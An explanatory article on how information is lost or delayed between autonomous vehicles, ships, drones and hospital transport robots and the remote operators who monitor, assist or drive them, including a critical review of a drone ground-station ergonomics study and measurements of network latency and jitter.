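# Communication and information failures between autonomous systems and their control centres

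## What does a control centre do for a machine that drives, sails or flies itself?

A control centre is a place from which people monitor, advise or control autonomous machines, such as driverless cars, uncrewed ships, drones, or the transport robots that carry food and linen around large hospitals. It is usually called a ground control station for drones and a remote operation centre for ships. Remote operators, the people who do this work, can rarely see the machine. They learn nearly everything about it through sensors, software, a data link and a screen, and they send instructions back by the same route. Communication and information failures are the losses, delays and misreadings that occur along that route.

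Control centres exist because automation has limits. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, report broad agreement that current driving systems cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can. Designers therefore define an operating domain, the set of conditions they build the machine to handle. For a road vehicle, Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems*, include the area and type of road, the weather, the other traffic allowed there, the speed limits and the hours of operation. For ships, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, also want a description of each situation the ship must handle and of whether the people or the automation are responsible for it.

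Fallback is what a machine does by itself to get to a safe state when it reaches the edge of its domain or something on board breaks. A car can usually stop. Guidance from the industry consortium AVSC (2023) calls for a driverless car to bring itself into a "minimal risk condition" and allows it to request help from a person elsewhere. An aircraft cannot park in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a flight plan. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, describes drones that climb to regain a lost radio signal or fly to a preset position.

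### Monitoring, assistance and driving

What a remote operator does depends on who decides and who moves the machine.

In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more machines and steps in only when needed. Until then, the software makes the decisions and controls the movement. Singapore introduced driverless metro trains in 2003 and had staff watch them from an operations centre. Hoem and colleagues report that most of those trains had staff aboard again by 2018. A driver on a broken-down train can assess the fault at once, but if the train has no staff aboard, someone has to get there first.

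In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a course of action, and the machine carries out the movement itself. On the road, robotaxis use this arrangement. According to Waymo's own account, *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody drives its cars remotely or watches them continuously. The car's software sends a request for information, an agent replies, and the software can use or reject the reply. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This can only work if most cars need no help most of the time.

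In remote driving, a person at a distance directly steers, accelerates and brakes a car, ship or aircraft. At sea, the control centre's work can change during a voyage. Hoem and colleagues describe a ship that people in a control centre operate closely in heavy traffic outside a harbour, but that runs under its own automation in quiet open water.

The British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring, assistance and driving as remote operation, but Shi and colleagues recognise only assistance and driving. They treat monitoring as part of both, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for. They distinguish assistance from driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, which senses, plans and then acts. An operator whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, while one whose input goes straight to the controllers or actuators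 is driving. The distinction does not depend on the equipment the operator uses. For example, if the software mistakes a shadow on the road for an obstacle, an operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether to go round it or over it, and the vehicle could treat that movement only as an answer, without turning its own wheels to match.

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) puts the arrangements between these two ends in order. Under direct control, the operator has a steering wheel and pedals. Under shared control, the operator still has them, but a controller on the vehicle overrides commands that would cause a collision. The operator can instead send a path with set speeds, which the vehicle follows exactly, or click a few points on a map or camera image and let the vehicle plan its own way along them. The operator does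 even less when choosing one of several paths the software proposes, or when outlining a doubtful object and marking the area as free. A slow connection matters less when the operator does less of the driving, but more of the vehicle's own software has to work. This is a problem, since the vehicle usually needs help because part of that software has just failed.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

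Large drones fit these categories badly. Hobbs notes that over a satellite link, a second or more can pass before a pilot sees the effect of a command on the screen. An aircraft that needed constant hand-flying would be hard to control with that delay and would not survive an interruption in the link. Virtually all large drones therefore have automation that keeps them flying, while the pilot sets a height or a holding pattern. As in remote assistance, the aircraft carries out the movement, but the pilot gives orders rather than advice.

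Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The idea owes much to Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His early work on it with William Verplank, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), dealt with machines that search and handle objects under water. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), gives the standard definition. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and effectors.

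Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience, very little of which resembles steering. The 1984 report had already pointed out that supervisory control takes manual work away from people but still depends on their decisions and is vulnerable to their errors. This is the reason for the design aim that Johnsen and colleagues call meaningful human control, under which a competent person is able and motivated to influence the machine in the right way at the right time.

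Good decisions need situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot in one of the focus groups that Hobbs draws on described losing this awareness. The drone's throttle had stuck, so the aircraft did not level off at the height the pilot had set. The pilot would have felt this in a cockpit, but the control station had only digital gauges fed by a delayed link, and the pilot could not tell that the aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet too high.

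### The information chain

Shi and colleagues model communication between a car and its control centre as an exchange between two information processors, one technical and one human, with equipment on each side that translates between them. The same model applies to ships, drones and robots, and information can be lost at each step.

1. The machine senses its surroundings with cameras, laser scanners and other instruments. Snow, heavy rain and fog all caused trouble for the sensors of the Norwegian shuttle buses that Hoem and colleagues reviewed.
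2. Software interprets the readings, sorts them into objects and predicts where those objects will go. It may get this wrong without any sign of doubt. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman singles out the vehicle that is confused, does not detect its own confusion and so never calls for help.
3. The machine selects and encodes what to send, because the sensor data are too bulky to transmit as they are. What the cameras leave out of the frame, the operator never gets; a drone's camera may offer only a narrow tunnel of a view.
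4. The machine transmits. Hills can block the signal, and people can cut it by accident. Hobbs mentions wrong frequencies, loose cables and a screen lock that shuts the pilot out.
5. The workstation decodes the data and displays them. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), an experiment in which 18 people drove a car-sized vehicle remotely through an obstacle course, warns of displays that bury the operator in irrelevant or unclear information.
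6. The operator works out what the display means. One of the pilots quoted by Hobbs ordered a holding pattern and watched the aircraft turn the opposite way. The pilot overrode it, ordered the pattern again, and got the same turn.
7. The operator decides, and the decision can go stale. A drone crew programmed what their aircraft should do after a lost link, the state in which machine and control centre can no longer exchange data, and did not update the plan as the flight went on. By the time the next crew took over and found the mistake, the plan would have sent the aircraft through terrain.
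8. The operator gives a command, and software turns it into something the machine can process, for instance by joining clicked points into a path. Reasons do not survive the conversion. If an operator plots a wide path past a parked van because its door is opening, the machine receives the path and hears nothing of the door.
9. The machine checks the command and acts. Where the operator has sent only points, the vehicle may depart from them somewhat, as Majstorović and colleagues explain. A worse outcome is that the check gives way to the human answer. Shi and colleagues point out that an assurance that the road is clear can lead the software to ignore an object it had already detected. In that situation they make it mandatory for the operator to keep watching.

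Passengers, police and other traffic are outside this chain, but they have information it needs and are affected when it fails. A passenger may know something that no sensor picked up. Police officers at a crash need a person to talk to, and Waymo keeps a separate team for emergency responders and for the aftermath of collisions. Other drivers mostly have only the machine's movements to go by. *Accidents with Automated Vehicles* (Jenssen, Moen and Johnsen, 2019) attributes 19 of 21 collisions in Google's Californian tests to drivers who ran into the back of the car at traffic lights. They expected it to continue through a yellow light, but it was programmed to stop.

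### The transport robots at St. Olav's Hospital

St. Olav's Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, has operated a chain of this kind indoors since 2006. It began with seven robots and has had 21 since 2010. They carry 70 to 80 tonnes of medicine, food, clothes and rubbish a week along fixed routes at about 2 kilometres an hour, opening doors and reserving lifts by themselves. When a robot runs into a conflict that its program cannot resolve, it signals a control centre staffed by one or two people, and the operator either intervenes from there or walks to the spot. Operators at most other control centres cannot make up for a poor picture of a problem by walking over to look at it.

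Several of the collisions began at the first steps of the chain, before the centre could help. According to Jenssen and colleagues, the laser scanner covered too narrow a vertical range, so it registered the gap under a forklift as free space. Robots drove into forklifts several times, and also into stepladders. The hospital hung a black rubber skirt under the forklift to give the scanner something to detect. The robots also steer by the wall, so a badly placed pallet could shift a robot sideways and sometimes into the pallets. A robot whose scanner registers a clear floor ahead has no conflict to report. These robots resembled Koopman's confused vehicle, but they moved at 2 kilometres an hour, which largely explains why the consequences were mild.

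Johnsen and colleagues estimated how often such things happened from interviews and their own analysis, because the hospital's statistics did not readily show distances or incidents. They estimated that each robot ran for four hours and covered about 8 kilometres a day, and that the fleet covered 42,226 kilometres a year. The yearly figure is less exact than it looks, because it is the daily estimate multiplied by 21 robots and 250 days. On the same basis, they estimated 100 to 130 minor incidents a year and gave a rate of 2.4 per 1,000 kilometres. That rate matches the lower count, while the upper count gives about 3.1.

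They also estimated that staff had to change components after around 15 emergency stops a year. Hoem and colleagues later cited the earlier paper but gave 15 stops for each robot, which looks like a mistake. The earlier paper's rate of 0.36 stops per 1,000 kilometres fits only a total of 15 for the whole fleet, and Jenssen and colleagues give the same total. They found no report of an injury at St. Olav's in 11 years of operation, although a nurse at another Norwegian hospital with the same system had a minor injury in a collision with a robot in 2009.

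The lifts brought the robots into conflict with people. Oslo universitetssykehus (2023), the university hospital in Oslo, explains that robots of this type can take a lift only when it is empty, and that staff and visitors cannot use the lift while the robot is inside. At St. Olav's the robots play recorded messages such as "Elevator is reserved – please move out of elevator". These messages let bystanders know what the robot is about to do but give the robot no information about them, and a lift is reserved regardless of who is waiting outside. A person in the control centre had to resolve some of these conflicts. Robots sometimes blocked all other use of a lift, including the transport of critically ill patients, and Johnsen and colleagues report duplicate lifts as the remedy.

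Software updates sometimes caused the doors and lifts to stop responding to the robots' signals. Different companies supplied the robots, doors and lifts, and a supplier that tests only its own product can easily miss a fault in the connection between two products. Johnsen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every update in the complete system.

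## What did Waraich and colleagues find about drone control stations?

Accident investigators have traced some losses of military drones to the control centre itself, such as to glare on a screen or a badly placed button, whereas most of the trouble at St. Olav's began with the robots' sensors or the building. Qaisar Waraich, an engineer who had worked on ground control stations, asked whether designers could prevent such accidents with an existing standard for office computers. Waraich's doctoral dissertation, *Heterogeneous Design Approach for Ground Control Stations to Marginalize Human Factors Mishaps* (2013), gives the full method and data. *Minimizing Human Factors Mishaps in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Waraich, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) presents the survey as a journal article, which is the version later safety reviews cite.

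Human factors is the science of fitting equipment and work to human abilities and limits. Its professional society in the United States publishes the office standard, ANSI/HFES 100-2007, which first appeared in 1988. Designers have also used the standard for emergency dispatch centres, factories and power plants. One half sets measurable limits for devices such as displays, keyboards, mice, trackballs, joysticks and touch screens. The other half covers the operator's comfort, including posture, furniture, lighting, noise and temperature. Waraich and colleagues studied only the half on devices, because early research suggested that it had more bearing on accidents.

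Drone stations had no ergonomics standard of their own, not even among the US Department of Defense's thousands of military standards. Early Air Force stations copied the cockpit, with a joystick, a throttle and rudder controls. As automation took over more of the flying, many stations came to look like desks with screens, a keyboard and a mouse. Waraich reasoned that the office standard applies to drone stations too if they have the same devices as offices and people use them in the same way.

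### Five accidents

Waraich and colleagues describe five mishaps in which the layout of the control station played a part. "Mishap" is the US military's term for an accident that hurts someone or damages a drone, and the military grades mishaps by cost and injury.

In 2001, an operator could not turn a screen away from glare because its mount was fixed. The operator misread the airspeed, came in too fast and lost a $1.5 million drone in a hard landing. In 2005, the lighting inside another station produced glare that the operator could reduce but not remove. This operator misread the landing confirmation and shut down the engine while the drone was still in the air, which cost $4.35 million. The standard has guidance on screen supports, viewing angles and anti-glare screens.

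In an accident that Waraich dates to 2006, the landing-gear button was on the side of a joystick, where the thumb had to strain to reach it. During the approach, the operator pressed the ignition switch by mistake, stopped the engine and lost a $1.5 million drone. The crash may be older, since 2006 seems to be the year of the study that reported it. The standard specifies the shape of buttons and how far a hand should have to reach for them.

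In 2009, a drone had just touched down when its operator, hurrying through menus with a trackball, hit a key on the keyboard beside it. The keystroke changed the drone's destination, and the drone swerved off the landing strip, causing $350,000 of damage. The standard specifies how much clearance devices need.

The cause of the 2010 accident is the least certain. The operator had developed tennis elbow from working a joystick with one elbow on an armrest that was too high and could not be adjusted. During a landing, the joystick moved left, a wing hit the runway, and the $2.75 million drone burned. According to the investigation, sudden elbow pain may have caused the movement. The joystick tilted as far as 55 degrees, 10 degrees more than the standard allows.

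Waraich says only that the standard might have helped in these cases, which is fair. In two of them, though, the more direct remedy is in the half of the standard that the study left out. Better lighting would have dealt with the glare in the 2005 case, and an adjustable armrest would have dealt with the sore elbow. In *Minimizing HF Mishaps in UAS*, the slides for an October 2013 talk, Waraich (2013) gives the cause of the 2010 accident simply as "improper seating". Waraich picked these accidents as examples of bad layout, so they don't show how common such accidents are.

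An interview in the dissertation suggests that small errors of this kind are much more common than crashes. The operator of a large autonomous drone admitted to sending it wrong data at least a dozen times in five years. The operator blamed many of these errors on a screen mounted too high, which made it uncomfortable to look up and check an entry. When the drone began to behave oddly, it was usually flying high enough for the operator to correct the error in time. Nobody had to report these errors. The drone's data log recorded them, but nobody analysed it to find out why they happened.

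### The survey

Waraich began with 40 possible stations and cut them to 24, all for drones weighing more than about 20 pounds. Each had an operator with at least six months' experience on it who was willing to take part. Half of the stations were semi-autonomous, which means the operator mainly supervises but can also steer to some extent with a joystick. The other half were autonomous stations, where the operator can change the mission but cannot steer. Programme managers and engineers for all 24 said they had not applied any human-factors standard when they designed or tested their station.

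Next, the operators filled in a questionnaire on the devices at their station. It listed the devices in the standard and left room to add others. Twenty operators, with 2 to 15 years of experience, returned it. The table shows the share of stations that had each device.

| Device | All 20 stations | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
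| Mouse | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trackball | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Joystick | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Touch panel | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Gamepad | 10% | 0% | 20% |

Waraich and colleagues counted 127 devices, of which 125, or 98%, were within the standard. This percentage is the study's best-known figure. The only exceptions were two gamepads, which two stations used for moving through menus.

In the last phase, 23 operators compared six devices with their office counterparts. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how strongly they agreed that each device was similar in shape, function, physical settings and software settings, once for normal operation and once for an emergency they remembered. Every operator gave displays, mice, trackballs and touch panels a 7 on every question. Keyboards scored almost as high, with 9% of operators giving a 6 for function.

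Only the joystick's ratings varied much. Its average rating for function fell from 5.83 in normal operation to 5.61 in emergencies, and its average for shape fell from 5.96 to 5.87. The averages for its physical and software settings stayed at 6.48 and 6.78. No operator disagreed that the joysticks were similar. Waraich attributes the slightly lower ratings for emergencies to the delay on satellite links, which forces operators to move the stick more carefully.

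Waraich then compared the normal ratings with the emergency ratings using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The p-value was 0.983. Waraich took this as confirmation that people use the devices in the same way at drone stations and in offices, and concluded that the standard applies.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The 98% is the share of devices that a standard covers. It is easy to misread, especially in the article's abstract, which calls workstations and control stations "up to 98% similar". A keyboard counts towards the total whether it has enough room around it or sits right against the trackball, as it did in 2009. All five accidents involved displays, keyboards, trackballs or joysticks, all of which the standard covers, so a station could score 100% and still have every fault that led to the crashes.

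Waraich's choice of stations also pushed the figure up. The shortlist left out handheld stations, and stations for remote driving with a throttle and rudder controls, because they do not resemble a computer workstation, so some of the similarity found in the remaining stations is a result of the selection. The selection also weakens the link to the accidents of 2006 and 2010. According to Waraich, operators at the surveyed stations used joysticks only for manoeuvres in flight. The operators in the accidents had a hand on the joystick while landing, so their drones may well have had the kind of station that the survey excluded.

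The shares in the table imply 91 devices at 20 stations, not 127. Perhaps Waraich counted several screens at some stations, but the dissertation doesn't explain the difference. The result is the same either way, since 89 out of 91 is also 98%.

The statistical test is a more serious problem because it does not address the question. It compares ratings of drone stations in normal use with ratings of drone stations in an emergency, and includes no ratings of office workstations. Even for that comparison, a high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, not that none exists, and with nearly every answer at the top of the scale, there was very little to detect. Waraich also treated the two sets of ratings as independent, although they came from the same 23 people. The ratings themselves are better evidence of similarity, because experienced operators said directly that their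 mouse was like an office mouse, though few people would have doubted this.

The joystick ratings have a further weakness. Only half the stations had a joystick, but the percentages that Waraich reports fit 23 answers, so all 23 operators appear to have rated it. Similarly, only a quarter of the stations had touch panels, but all 23 operators rated them as identical to office ones in an emergency. Some operators may have known these devices from other stations, while others may have been guessing.

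The study could not compare stations that follow the standard with stations that do not, because none of the 24 developers had used any such standard. Waraich acknowledges this gap, the study's largest, calls the results "very preliminary and limited", and recommends that someone apply the standard and then count the accidents. The survey does support the modest conclusion that the standard's clauses on devices fit nearly all the devices at desk-like drone stations. Following those clauses would probably cost little and might prevent some accidents, though the study did not measure how many.

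### How many accidents begin at the workstation?

The possible benefit depends on how many accidents come from poor ergonomics at the station. Waraich draws on four analyses of military records. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) covered the Army in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*. Rogers and colleagues published a broader review the same year, and Thompson and Tvaryanas published analyses in 2005 and 2008. For each analysis, Waraich gives the share of mishaps that involved human factors, and the share of those that involved the station's ergonomics. Multiplying the two gives the share of all mishaps that involved the station's ergonomics.

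| Analysis, as Waraich reports it | Involved human factors | Of these, station ergonomics | Share of all mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and colleagues, 2004 | 61% | 19% | 12% |
| Rogers and colleagues, 2004 | 69% | 16% | 11% |
| Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2005 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2008 | 50% | 19% | 10% |

On these figures, somewhere between a tenth and a seventh of drone mishaps involved the ergonomics of the station. The dissertation's abstract makes the share look higher because it pairs the 69% from one analysis with the 25% from another. Multiplying them gives 17%, which doesn't match the result of any of the four analyses.

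Other figures circulated later in 2013. Waraich's slides give "up to 43%" as the share of human-factors mishaps due to station ergonomics, which would be about 30% of all mishaps, or twice the highest figure in the table. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's press release for the article, *Workstation design improvements for drone operators may reduce costs, mishaps, researchers suggest* (2013), gives 43 as the number of mishaps involving station-related human factors that the Marines and the Army reported in 2006 and 2007. Somebody may have turned a count into a percentage, or the reverse. Neither document shows where the number came from, and the four analyses do not support 43% as a share.

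One row of the table is also doubtful. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the Army analysis differently. Williams reports that Manning and colleagues found human error in 18 of 56 accidents, or 32%, and that the 61% is the share of those 18 that involved an unsafe act by an individual. Williams adds that the analysis did not identify specific design faults in any of the systems, and gives this as the reason for a second analysis. If Williams is right, the 12% in the table should be about 6%, which is 19% of 32%.

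The 2005 figure is better supported. Aviation Today's *Input/Output Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) also reports that the analysis found human factors in 133 of 221 accidents across the US services between 1994 and 2003. The article adds that a Defense Department study had put human error at 17%, and others at 34% to 51%. Some of this spread arises because the classification schemes define human factors differently.

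The type of drone also matters. Williams found human factors in 21% of accidents with the Army's Shadow, 28% with the Navy's Pioneer, 47% with the Army's Hunter and 67% with the Air Force's Predator. The biggest problem with the Hunter and the Pioneer was landing. A pilot standing beside the runway landed these drones with a hand-held controller, and left and right were reversed whenever the drone flew towards the pilot. Landing errors of this kind accounted for 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68. An office standard does not help with this problem, because the pilot is not at a desk. The Shadow avoided it by landing automatically, but the automatic landing system failed in 6 of the 24 Shadow accidents.

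The Predator had the highest share. Its pilots flew it with a joystick and rudder pedals, so its station was among those that Waraich's survey excluded. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, analysed 95 mishaps and safety incidents, all involving Predators. The 2008 analysis in the last row of the table is by the same two researchers and also covers 95 reports, probably the same ones. If so, some of the evidence that station ergonomics causes accidents comes from a station quite unlike those that Waraich compared with an office desk.

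### How later reviews use the study

Later reviews have often cited the study for the accident rate of drones, which it did not measure. The dissertation puts the rate at 100 to 200 times that of crewed aircraft and cites three earlier sources, one of which, Williams, says only that the rate is much higher. The press release gives a figure of 50 times and attributes it to the Defense Department. Johnsen and colleagues cite the article for 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for crewed aircraft. *Safety, autonomy, remote control and operations of industrial transport systems*, a research proposal from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, cites the article for a rate 100 to 200 times that of crewed aircraft and says the investigation documented it.

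The range is so wide partly because drones differ so much. Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, gives lifetime rates of 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the Predator and 4.58 for its larger successor, the Reaper. Both are far below 50. If crewed aircraft have one mishap per 100,000 hours, these drones would be about five to eight times as accident-prone. The sources may also differ in how much damage makes an accident count. A single ratio for "drones" therefore means little unless it specifies the type of aircraft and the damage threshold.

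In a review, Johnsen and colleagues cite the article when they write that the main causes of drone mishaps relate to poor attention to human-factors science, such as poor design of ground control centres. The figures behind the article don't support this if "main" means most. Waraich reports that station ergonomics played a part in 10% to 15% of mishaps, and Williams found that for most types of drone, mechanical and electrical failures mattered at least as much as human error. Johnsen and colleagues also quote a separate reliability estimate in which 411 of roughly 1,000 drone failures were in the power plant and 273 in the ground control system.

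Johnsen and colleagues also cite the article in their conclusions for a broader recommendation, that human control and assistance through control centres must be designed on the science of human factors to avoid more accidents. The recommendation is reasonable, and it also rests on their wider review, which covers cars, trains and ships as well as drones. Waraich and colleagues describe a handful of accidents in which the layout of a station probably mattered, and they report that none of 24 developers had used a human-factors standard. But they did not test the recommendation by comparing a station designed on human-factors principles with one that was not, and they did not study a person giving advice to a machine that drives itself.

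### Newer accident records

Later records give some idea of the scale of the problem, but do not show whether station design has improved. The US Air Force had 271 drone mishaps of the three most serious classes from fiscal year 2011 to 2017, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*. This averages about 39 a year, with no clear trend. Because these are counts rather than rates, they do not show whether flying became safer per hour.

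The Army's record is less encouraging. Its safety centre reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* that mishap rates for the Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle rose over fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Equipment failures still caused most mishaps, but those involving human error increased significantly. The Army links the rise to rapid growth in the number of drones and the demand for them.

Changing definitions complicate comparisons over longer periods. When Williams wrote in 2004, $1 million of damage put an accident in Class A, the most serious class. By 2023 the threshold was $2.5 million, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). An accident that cost $1.5 million, like the one in 2001, might now fall into a lower class unless it destroyed the aircraft. The classes also don't depend on cause. Class A includes any fatal accident,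 such as one in September 2023 in which a Reaper's propeller killed a worker during ground testing.

Taranto's study comes closest to testing whether the station matters. Air Force crews flew the Predator and the Reaper from the same type of station, although the two aircraft handle differently. If the aircraft shaped the errors, the pattern of errors should differ between them. Taranto compared 88 mishaps from 2006 to 2011 that involved human error and that investigators had already sorted into standard categories. Of the 20 detailed categories available for a statistical model, only organisational climate helped to distinguish Predator mishaps from Reaper mishaps. Taranto concluded that requirements for human performance should depend on the station rather than the aircraft.

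This is suggestive, but like Waraich's test, it relies on a failure to find a difference, which is weak evidence that there isn't one. The crews also shared an air force, training and procedures, any of which could have produced similar errors. A stronger test would keep the aircraft the same and change the station.

### NASA's guidelines

*Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, by Hobbs and Shively, describes a different approach from Waraich's, a NASA programme to write guidelines for the control stations of civilian drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The paper accurately cites the survey by Waraich and colleagues to show that many stations now use screens, menus and point-and-click devices from consumer electronics. Hobbs and Shively also agree that designers could have prevented some interface problems by following an existing rule. Other problems are new, and no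 existing rule covers them.

NASA's method starts with the pilot's tasks rather than the devices. For each task, the developers ask what information the pilot needs and what the pilot must be able to enter. Managing the data link, for example, includes confirming that the station is connected to the right aircraft and monitoring signal strength. The pilot may therefore need a display of signal strength and the area the link covers. The developers then ask whether that display should use text, graphics or sound, and when it should warn that the link is about to be lost.

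The developers provide guidelines only for tasks where an error could have serious consequences. For each of these tasks, they first look for a regulation that covers it, then for an existing drone standard, and then for a general human-factors standard. They write a new guideline only if none of these works. The office standard seems to belong at the third step, where it would supply ready-made answers about the physical equipment.

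Hobbs and Shively also want guidelines to say what a station must achieve and let designers decide how. A guideline might require an alert when the pilot loses contact with the aircraft, without specifying the alert's form. They worry that detailed rules could lock in current designs while the technology is still changing. However, guidelines of this kind are harder to check. An inspector can measure a joystick's 45 degrees in a minute, but has to run tests with pilots to find out whether an alert gets their attention.

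### What reaches the operator

Waraich's dissertation lists five things to evaluate at a drone station: whether the operator can read the displays, whether the operator can interpret them, physical ergonomics, communication and workload. The study covers only physical ergonomics, so it examines equipment such as screens and keys but not the information that passes through them. It assumes that the operator's workload resembles that of an office worker who handles a lot of text, data and graphics. It leaves out communication between crew members because they use separate equipment for it.

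Williams found that, apart from landings controlled by pilots beside the runway, a common theme in the accidents was that crews did not know what they, or the software, had told the aircraft to do. In one Hunter accident, a member of the ground crew had switched off the autopilot, and the flight crew had no display that showed this. On the Predator's keyboard, the sequence of keys that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that cut the engine. The keyboard could have had this fault even if it met every clause on size, spacing and reach.

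An Army crew lost a Shadow drone through a command they did not know was still active. They had earlier ordered a different, damaged Shadow to stop its engine, but its antenna was broken and it never received the command. The station's software kept waiting for a reply. When the crew took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent it the pending command, which stopped its engine and brought it down. The crew had skipped items on a checklist, but the station also gave them no clear sign that the command was still pending.

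The Air Force's Global Hawk, a large drone that flies a preprogrammed route, had a similar accident on the ground. After an unplanned landing, the crew ordered it to taxi. They did not know that a fault in the planning software had set a taxi speed of 155 knots for that point on the route. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, where its nose gear collapsed. Williams recommends that crews be able to see an aircraft's planned speed when they order it to taxi.

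## What happens when the link is slow or drops out?

The Army crew who lost a Shadow to a pending command had a link problem as well as a display problem, because the first drone had a broken antenna and never received the order. Most messages do arrive, but always with some delay. This delay, called latency, is the time between an event and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. Both kinds affect a remote driver, who reacts to an old picture and whose reaction then takes time to reach the vehicle.

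### Where the delay comes from

*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical delays for each step between a car and a remote driver.

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| The camera captures a frame | 17–33 ms |
| The vehicle's computer compresses the video | 17–50 ms |
| The network carries the video to the control centre | 25–50 ms |
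| The workstation decodes the video | 17–32 ms |
| The screen displays it | about 44 ms |
| The operator reacts | at least 200 ms |
| The network carries the command back | 32 ms |
| The vehicle begins to steer or brake | roughly 17–33 ms |

The last row is an inference, since the review gives a combined 50 milliseconds for sensing and actuation. Without the operator, the steps total about 185 to 260 milliseconds. The network accounts for only about a third of that, so a faster network can't remove most of the delay.

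A test with a real car supports this. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, connected a modified Kia Soul in Luxembourg City to a driving station over a commercial 5G network. Data took 28 milliseconds to cross the network and return, and a driving command took 47 milliseconds to be sent and acknowledged. Video took 202 milliseconds on average to get from the camera to the screen, and sometimes more than 300. They measured the video delay by filming two clocks side by side, a method accurate to about 50 milliseconds. The car's steering could lag behind the station's wheel by as much as 750 milliseconds. They judged the system safe below 20 km/h based on the delays, without testing how well people avoided obstacles.

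A latency figure means little without the start and end points of the measurement. The same system's latency could correctly be given as 28, 47 or 202 milliseconds, depending on which points are used.

### Why variation can be worse than a constant delay

Kamtam and colleagues consider variation in the delay, known as jitter, a bigger problem for remote driving than the size of the delay. An operator can get used to a constant delay by turning the wheel a little early and waiting for the result. If the delay keeps changing, the vehicle seems to respond promptly on one bend and late on the next, and the operator cannot tell whether to steer more or wait. The workstation can smooth out the variation by holding back video frames that arrive early, but then nearly every frame is as late as the slow ones.

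Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured how much the delay varies on ordinary phone networks. They drove around three loops in Minneapolis about 70 times over six months, sending camera and laser-scanner data to a server in the same region. They aimed to deliver each video frame within 100 milliseconds, but 29% of frames missed this target when the camera sent raw video. Strong compression cut this to 0.5% for one camera, though it reduced picture quality somewhat. Even with this compression, 13% of frames were late when they combined three cameras.

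Only half a percent of frames were late, but they came in clusters. In one bad spell, the delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such spells could last more than 30 seconds. Many coincided with a handover, when the phone connection switches from one mast to the next. Frames took 86% longer on average during a handover, and the connection sometimes switched back and forth between masts within 15 seconds. Frames that could not be sent queued up in the vehicle and delayed the ones behind them.

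A control centre relies on data that the vehicle uploads, but phone companies build their networks mainly for downloading. Four cameras and one laser scanner would need about 309 megabits per second, but the network that Fezeu and colleagues mainly used averaged 78 megabits per second for uploads. The raw laser data took about 6 seconds to arrive. Commands are much smaller and took a median of 17 milliseconds, so an operator's command could arrive promptly but be based on a badly outdated picture.

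Direct evidence that jitter makes people worse at controlling machines is thinner than these measurements. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which varying delay on a 4G network made remote driving worse. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) reports a test with a surgical robot rather than a vehicle. Participants reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 milliseconds, and did equally well with 300. At a fixed 200 milliseconds, failures rose from two to four as jitter grew. This fits the idea that jitter matters more than the length of the delay, but two extra failures could easily be chance.

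### What American companies disclosed

On 3 February 2026, as part of a Senate investigation, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies for the average and worst-case latency of their remote assistance. Only Waymo and the trucking company Aurora replied that month, and the remaining replies are from March. Aurora (2026) gave no figure and argued that its trucks remain safe even if nobody answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures that some companies supplied later.

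| Company | Figure in its letter | Figure supplied later |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median one-way: 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | None |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, vehicle to centre | Worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | "A few hundred milliseconds" in total | 200 ms one-way |
| Motional | None | 300 ms vehicle to centre, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | None | Worst case 333 ms, direction not stated |
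| Aurora | None | None |
| Tesla | None | None |

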